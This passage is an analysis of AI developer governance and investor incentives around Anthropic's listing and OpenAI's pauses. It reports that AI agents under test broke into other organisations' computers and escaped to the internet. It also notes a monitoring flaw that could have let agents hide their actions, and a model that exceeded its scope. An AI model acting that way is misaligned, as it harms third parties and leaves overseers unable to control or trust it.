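If only a fraction α of an investor's portfolio gains by a proportion g, the break-even rule for an extinction risk p becomes

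p < αg/(1 + αg).

If only a fifth of her portfolio gains 25 percent, her wealth grows by 5 percent and the limit is about 5 percent, compared with 20 percent when everything she owns gains 25 percent.

That is still far too much risk for society. A 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and the rule includes none of them. Jones's formula, which does put a value on life, implies that an average American should accept at most about a 0.8 percent risk in return for 5 percent more spending. People who own no shares would face the same danger without receiving the shareholders' gains.

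The limit also rises as AI makes up more of the stock market. Marta Khomyn, who teaches finance at Adelaide University, estimates that about 44 percent of an S&P 500 index fund depends on AI's success, in CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). If all of that gained 25 percent, the investor would accept a risk of almost 10 percent. That figure is probably too high, because chipmakers and cloud companies wouldn't all gain 25 percent when one developer skipped its tests. Buying bonds is also a less effective way to avoid exposure to AI than it used to be. Five large technology companies issued 11 percent of new investment-grade US bonds in 2026, up from 2 percent in 2024, according to Khomyn.

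Many of these investors never decided to buy AI shares. Index funds must hold whatever is in the index, as Fortune (2026) explained when SpaceX's listing led index providers to change their rules for adding new companies. Anthropic will make up little of most indexes at first, according to Morningstar's *What the Anthropic IPO Means for Client Portfolios*, because these indexes count only the shares that outsiders can trade. The shares Anthropic sold to the public are roughly a twelfth of its outstanding shares.

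A fund can exclude tobacco or gambling fairly easily, but AUT's *What happens when AI giants go public?* points out that AI is part of the business of the world's largest listed companies. Norway faced a similar problem in November 2025, when its parliament suspended the oil fund's ethical exclusions pending a review, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest American technology companies. The dispute concerned those companies' business with Israel, not AI safety, but a fund that wanted to avoid AI risk would have to sell many of the same shares.

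### Why fund managers might stay quiet

A fund that can't sell can still press a company's managers to change course, but the fund's own manager earns very little by doing so. Suppose an index fund owns 5 percent of a $1.5 trillion developer, and its long campaign removes a 1 percent chance that the developer will collapse. The fund's clients gain $750 million on average. A fund manager that charges them 0.03 percent a year collects an extra $225,000 annually, which might pay for one or two specialists. Rival funds that hold the same stock get the same benefit without paying for the campaign.

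Campaigning can also bring lawsuits. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce output. The managers denied it. A fund that urged several AI developers to slow down together could face a similar accusation, even though a universal owner might want a coordinated slowdown.

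Investors express some sympathy for caution. Martin Whittaker runs JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveyed investors and the American public about AI in 2025. In Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025), he said that "investors are giving business leaders permission to focus on safety and social stability". But the findings in that article are about how companies should divide the profits from AI, not how much profit an investor would give up to delay a dangerous model.

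### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Shareholders normally elect directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive's staff decide what to sell. Shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model, so an owner who wants to stop a release has to persuade those people or replace them, which can take longer than the release.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't replace the company's leaders. The seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC, and it carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters. The seven also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or roughly 13 percent of those outstanding, according to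 Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. As thezvi points out, Anthropic can issue more shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent, so the company could raise a great deal of money while the founders keep control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but its four directors form a majority that could, and it can remove directors who disappoint it. The trust is therefore the body most likely to stop a release that the founders want.

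According to thezvi, however, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. An employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes would therefore have less personal wealth at stake in a release, though they might still want more money for their causes. The founders have also pledged 80 percent of their shares.

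It is also unclear whether the trustees would try to stop a release. Thezvi regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, who once led the US central bank. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known for AI research, but the head of a drug company should understand why a business might have to hold back a product until testing is finished. The arrangement has little history to judge it by, since directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in April 2026, as the business ethics professor Kingston noted.

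### Should investors be able to overrule a safety body?

Before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a supermajority of its investors could abolish the trust. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thought this made the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push for safety but won't go too far (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

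Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, had Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's in mind as a cautionary example. When the consumer goods company bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales through the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings. The next year Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights.

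AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, had already criticised the investors' power over Anthropic's trust in 2024, arguing that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Unlike Fried, who wanted to protect investors from the trustees, AI Lab Watch wanted the trustees to be able to resist investors. If the trust exists to stop a profitable but dangerous release, AI Lab Watch has the better argument, because that is when investors would be most likely to use their veto.

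### OpenAI and its nonprofit

OpenAI's safeguards look stronger on paper. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and the Foundation's safety committee can block a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set several conditions before letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. One is that the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions.

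Fried doubts that this will hold. He told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the terms interfered with a share sale. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would order a halt also oversee the business.

OpenAI's directors had already tried to use their power in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Safety was reportedly one of their concerns. The directors had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, but Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares pressed for his return, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back in five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned.

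Investors had no vote in the matter but got their way, because the developer couldn't have done much for its mission without staff or money. The outcome they wanted weakened the company's controls on its chief executive. Some employees may have backed Altman because they trusted him or disliked how the directors behaved, so the affair doesn't prove that people chose money over safety. But it suggests that a board can't halt a project for long if the staff and investors would rather take it somewhere else.

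### Founders who can outvote everyone

Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of Meta's. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk when it went public, according to The Straits Times. None of the three companies has an outside body like Anthropic's trust that can choose most of the directors.

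These founders could delay a model immediately, and other shareholders could not punish them with a takeover or a vote to remove them. The shareholder argument therefore works well at a company whose founder fears extinction, but if he thinks the danger is remote, the fears of millions of other shareholders make almost no difference.

### What the law lets directors do

Directors of an ordinary company have more freedom to spend money on safety than people often suppose, because American courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable information. A board that delays a model for six months can say that an accident would have cost the company more. Its legal defense is weaker if it admits that the delay will make shareholders poorer even in the long run and that it acted only to protect strangers.

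The law doesn't require directors to behave like universal owners either. The shareholder activist James McRitchie sued Meta's directors, arguing that because most of Meta's investors are diversified, the board should have considered the harm Meta did to the rest of their portfolios. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors' duties concern the value of their own company. A fund can therefore ask a developer to consider the fund's other holdings, but it can't sue the directors for refusing.

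Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic told investors that this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this status, which would be a small loss compared with the extra freedom.

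But the status allows caution more than it requires it. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the balance that directors strike, although people who own no shares would be the ones harmed by a reckless release. In a listed company, those suing must together hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The saver who put $200,000 into Anthropic's offering would need nine others with the same stake. Even then, a court would usually accept any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in the outcome. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

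### What shareholders have asked for

At most large American companies, shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. The results are usually advisory, so managers may ignore even a majority. Most of the prominent AI proposals have asked for information. At Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, about 36 percent of votes in December 2024 backed a proposal for a report on the risks in how the company obtains AI training data. Such a large minority embarrasses managers and may be enough to persuade them to produce a report.

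Earlier that year, shareholders asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. Both proposals got less than a fifth of the votes, but the founders controlled more than half of the votes at each company. More than a third of the other votes were in favor. Outside investors were fairly receptive to this modest request, but they couldn't pass it without the founders' votes.

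Getting a shareholder proposal to a vote has since become harder. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that, for the coming season, they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot, which made it easier for companies to exclude them. At Anthropic, according to KSL, the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote applies to shareholder proposals generally, so they can defeat any that reach a vote.

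A company can lose money by ignoring shareholders' concerns about safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings. Nobody knows how much Meta would have saved by listening to them. But the activists had identified a danger that later cost every shareholder money, including those who had voted against them.

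Large funds have mostly asked for better management of AI, too. In 2023, the manager of Norway's oil fund said it expected boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, explain that use openly, manage the risks and ensure that people oversee the systems. These requests are sensible, but a frontier developer could satisfy all of them and still release a model that it believed had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A fund worried about extinction would have to ask for something more specific, such as a limit on the risk a company may accept or a promise to let outsiders block a release.

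### Does going public make a developer safer?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks stock-market listings could help make AI developers safer. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, she argues that the public hasn't united behind AI safety rules partly because safety failures don't cost most people money. She expects that once their pensions include AI shares, accidents will cost them money, and investors will become a powerful group demanding openness about safety.

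Zhang proposes to build on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess whether their company's financial controls work, and at many companies an independent auditor must check that assessment. She would extend this to the controls that matter most for AI safety. For instance, a developer might have to show that it isolates its models from the internet during dangerous tests, and an auditor would look for weaknesses and report them.

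Such an audit could prevent some real failures. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained access to other organisations' computers without permission. According to Zhang, investigations traced the incidents to miscommunication between Anthropic and its testing partner and to their failure to secure the test environments. Even without understanding a model's reasoning, an auditor could find that nobody had checked a network connection. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (2026) also predicts that listings will bring more accountability and closer scrutiny of AI's costs to society.

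Khomyn is more sceptical. She argues in the CNA commentary that disclosure works when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it, and that with AI they can do neither. She wants governments to require independent tests before a powerful model is released and to make companies liable for what their agents do. Her objection is convincing for extinction but less so for a break-in at another company, which audited controls might prevent.

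Zhang also says that shareholders can hold managers accountable when an organisation fails. That is only partly true of Anthropic, because its shareholders can sell their shares or sue but can't vote the founders out. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts the company from some governance rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that helps choose directors, according to KSL.

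People who fear that listing will make developers less careful point to the pressure for growth every quarter. Investors were watching Anthropic's quarterly figures even before its shares began trading. After news that revenue had grown by about 45 percent in three months, more slowly than before, the company's value on prediction markets fell by around 4 percent, according to thezvi. The fall was small, and the founders' votes protect them from investors who want faster growth. But employees own shares too, and those who aren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. A delay that lowers the share price costs them money immediately, and they can leave for a competitor.

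Anthropic may face more pressure to keep growing from its bills than from its shareholders. Of the roughly $900 billion it has promised its suppliers, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. If a pause in new releases held revenue at the third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than it owes on those commitments alone. It could cover the difference for a while with the $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments in September and the money from the share sale. Anthropic made those commitments before the listing, so if it had stayed private, it would have had the same need to keep growing and less money to get through a pause.

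## What have AI developers done when safety cost them money or time?

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026 because they doubted it was safe. Most of the interruptions were short, and both companies kept releasing other models. Their motives are easier to judge if we know what each company gave up, whether its rivals also stopped, and who would have been harmed if it had continued.

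### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to download. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold too, and had not resumed it when it published its account on August 18.

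OpenAI found signs that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires strong safeguards while such a model is in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed its work on Astra and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

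OpenAI kept a safety promise even though it was expensive. It had some room to break it, because its leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations. It could also have used the lack of proof as an excuse to wait, since it had concluded only that it could not rule out the critical level.

OpenAI says the new security rules caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave a figure only for monitoring, in which automated systems track what a model does and alert staff. Monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it gave its warning about the model on August 7.

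In late September, OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause was broader than the one in August but shorter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, about a week after announcing the pause. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and fixed the flaws they found.

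A week may have been enough to close the gap that the model had used, but it is less clear whether it was enough to make the systems secure. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

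### A withheld model and a postponed share sale

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix these problems, because clients are likely to notice when an agent does more than they asked. It also had other models to sell, including one it released on September 22, so shelving Astra cost it only the income from an improved model.

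Altman announced that same month that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that going public would be "ill-advised" given everything that was happening with safety, and that nobody should accept a risk of human extinction, whether it was ten, eight or six percent. But TimesLIVE, which relayed the interview, also reported that in June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was already considering a delay until 2027. SpaceX's shares were falling at the time, which gave any large company a reason to delay going public.

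Market conditions first raised the question of whether to postpone the share sale, and safety concerns may have decided it. Waiting was potentially expensive, since Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its own offering, according to Hindustan Times. Postponing a share sale makes models safer only if managers spend the time they would have used to prepare the listing on safety, or feel freer to delay a product.

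### Anthropic's restraint before and after the incidents

Anthropic's models had also gained access to other organisations' computers during tests. The company paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and stopped letting outsiders test those models' hacking abilities. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the time it disclosed these pauses, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

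Fortune (2026) quoted Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped that next time companies would pause before they lost control of anything. The criticism of these pauses is fair, because both companies acted only after their agents had got into other people's systems.

Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. That delay began months before the summer's incidents and lasted much longer than any of the pauses that followed them. But the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, and he gave it shortly before the share sale.

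### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February, the same month it began to hold back Mythos, Anthropic weakened a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules. Earlier versions committed the company to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* described the third version as a major shift in the company's philosophy. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

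A company that is level with a rival will probably fall behind if it pauses, so Anthropic withdrew its promise for the cases in which keeping it would hurt the company most. Those cases may be the usual ones, because Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The change is defensible because a pause might achieve little if a less careful company went ahead anyway. Weakening a promise in advance is also more honest than breaking it later. But the first argument would justify Anthropic carrying on however dangerous its own model was, as long as a rival was close behind.

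### Money for new models and money for safety

Anthropic's September draft prospectus helps explain why a pause is unattractive. The company told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It described safety work as "resource-intensive", and said it had to divide limited funds between that work, computing power and expensive staff.

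Anthropic also admitted in the public version of its S-1 that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may get them wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These passages show that its managers consider the conflict between safety and income real enough to warn shareholders about. They don't prove that Anthropic puts money first, because such warnings are partly a legal precaution.

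The company gave no figure for its safety spending in the draft. But according to Hindustan Times, it had said earlier in September that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. If a developer used $5 billion worth of computing for research in a year, 6 percent would be $300 million.

One week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. Computing power is also an incomplete measure of effort, since examining how a finished model reasons may take far fewer chips than training a new one. Even so, 6 percent seems low for a company whose chief executive wrote that month that it had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI.

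OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring is the extra computing needed to watch particular work, so it doesn't show that OpenAI devotes more of its computing to safety. If that work made up a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, monitoring would add only 2 percent to the total. OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended would come on top of that. Comparing the companies would require each one's safety share of its total research computing, measured over the same period and with the same definition of safety.

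### What a company can do alone

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, argued that developers should slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which was speeding up progress, and a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed steps that different parties would have to take:

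- Each company can admit independent evaluators on its own. They would have access similar to an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would have to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need governments' support.
- Democratic governments would have to negotiate with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that everyone complied.

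Anthropic committed only to working with the evaluators, who need not slow it down much. Amodei said a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This matches the race models, in which a company will gladly accept a limit that also binds its rivals.

Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because he thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

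The evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in, but wrote that neither company gave them an employee's full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Governments have done little of the rest. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese leadership dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

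### The promise on listing day

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He attached no condition about rivals. Taken literally, his statement would require Anthropic to hold back an unsafe model even while a competitor overtook it, which is more than its February policy requires. Thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why he thought he would notice in time if AI could not be built safely.

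Investors showed in September how they could put pressure on AI developers. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost more than $600 billion on September 14 and 15 because traders worried that slower AI development would mean less spending on chips. Shares recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less, although enthusiasm for a new AI assistant from Meta also helped. The reassurance may have been true, but it means that investors have not yet had to accept a slowdown that cuts spending.

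### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic did slow down alone in one respect, by moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company wanted to make the model behave as intended more reliably and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that contain everything it has learned.

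Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by more than six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Smaller research projects continued.

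Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear instructions. At that pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would lose as much progress as it used to make in twelve, though Anthropic stopped only part of its work.

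Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have exposed it to lawsuits, so it probably did move the date. Investors seemed untroubled, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Part of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day.

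Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let officials extend the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that the shorter wait, 14 days per generation of models, would delay an AI that nobody could stop by only 84 days. He assumed that such an AI was six generations away and that no progress happened during each wait. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed legal minimum would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

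Amodei replies in effect that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Häggström thinks that a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and Scott Alexander has argued against it. If one company stopped, whether people would be safer would depend largely on whether its rivals slowed down or rushed to take its place, and nobody has tested which they would do.

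### What the other developers did

Other companies were more willing to endorse a slowdown than to carry one out. By August the frontier developers had settled on the mild word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to let evaluators in too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

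In September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. If Meta did delay the model, a company can hold back a product without an industry-wide agreement. But Zuckerberg was arguing against a collective limit, so he had an obvious reason to mention Meta's caution.

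Google seems to have kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so customers had new alternatives while Anthropic delayed. Google had some of the same evidence as Anthropic and OpenAI, because it had found that its own agents had also broken out of test environments. The releases don't prove that Google was careless, because it may have tested those models thoroughly.

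Anthropic and OpenAI also kept selling AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. On November 30, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. The company asked other developers to make the same commitment, but set no capability limit or timetable.

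### Why did they stop?

Some observers think the companies are sincerely worried. Others think they want a good reputation and favourable rules, or that they stop only when a danger threatens their own business. The last of these views would be easier to defend if the companies had mainly been protecting themselves:

| Step | Who was in danger | Had something already gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Mostly outsiders | Not when the delay began |
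| OpenAI pauses training in the summer and in September | Organisations its agents might attack | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training | Organisations its agents might attack | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers and outsiders | In the company's own tests |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Anthropic, if thieves took the model, and outsiders, if they misused it or it misbehaved | No, according to Amodei |

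Outsiders faced most of the direct harm, but it had also become a business problem. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that came to light within two months. Australia's deputy prime minister called one breach "utterly unacceptable", and OpenAI apologised to the country. A company that cared only about its contracts and legal bills would also have had reason to pause. The pauses after these incidents are therefore consistent with either sincere worry or self-protection, and they also helped the companies' reputations.

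Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is better evidence of sincerity, because it came before the summer's incidents and the company could have sold the model. The delay to the next model is more ambiguous. Even if Anthropic cared only about profit, it would have wanted better security, because anyone who stole the weights could use for free what it had paid to develop.

Several critics suspect that the warnings serve to attract investors or keep competitors out. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the largest developers were building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the call for a slowdown came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear close to a product launch or a financing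 event. That pattern proves little, because Anthropic launched models or reached a stage of its share sale so often that autumn that most dates fell close to one of these events.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for the critics' view. According to Tech Trenches, the company circulated a draft law in October under which only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part about state rules. In November, Amodei asked for officials to have broader powers to block models and for states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company that wanted only weak rules would be unlikely to ask for this, but large developers can also afford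 such rules more easily than newcomers can.

Amodei would say that a company can be sincerely concerned about safety and also want a good reputation for it. His strategy is to make caution benefit the company that practises it, so that other companies copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those employers then become much more interested in the practice. If this works, a company can do the right thing partly for the credit. It works less well for precautions that outsiders can't see, or that are so expensive that a better reputation could never make up the cost.

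These pauses were mostly over hacking, theft and agents that exceeded their instructions, which are dangers humanity could survive. They are therefore only indirect evidence of what the companies would do if they thought a model might kill everyone. So far, the companies have accepted delays of a few weeks or months on some models while selling others. Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining again if its safety work isn't good enough by January 2027. A second delay would be stronger evidence than the first, especially if a competitor had overtaken Anthropic by then.
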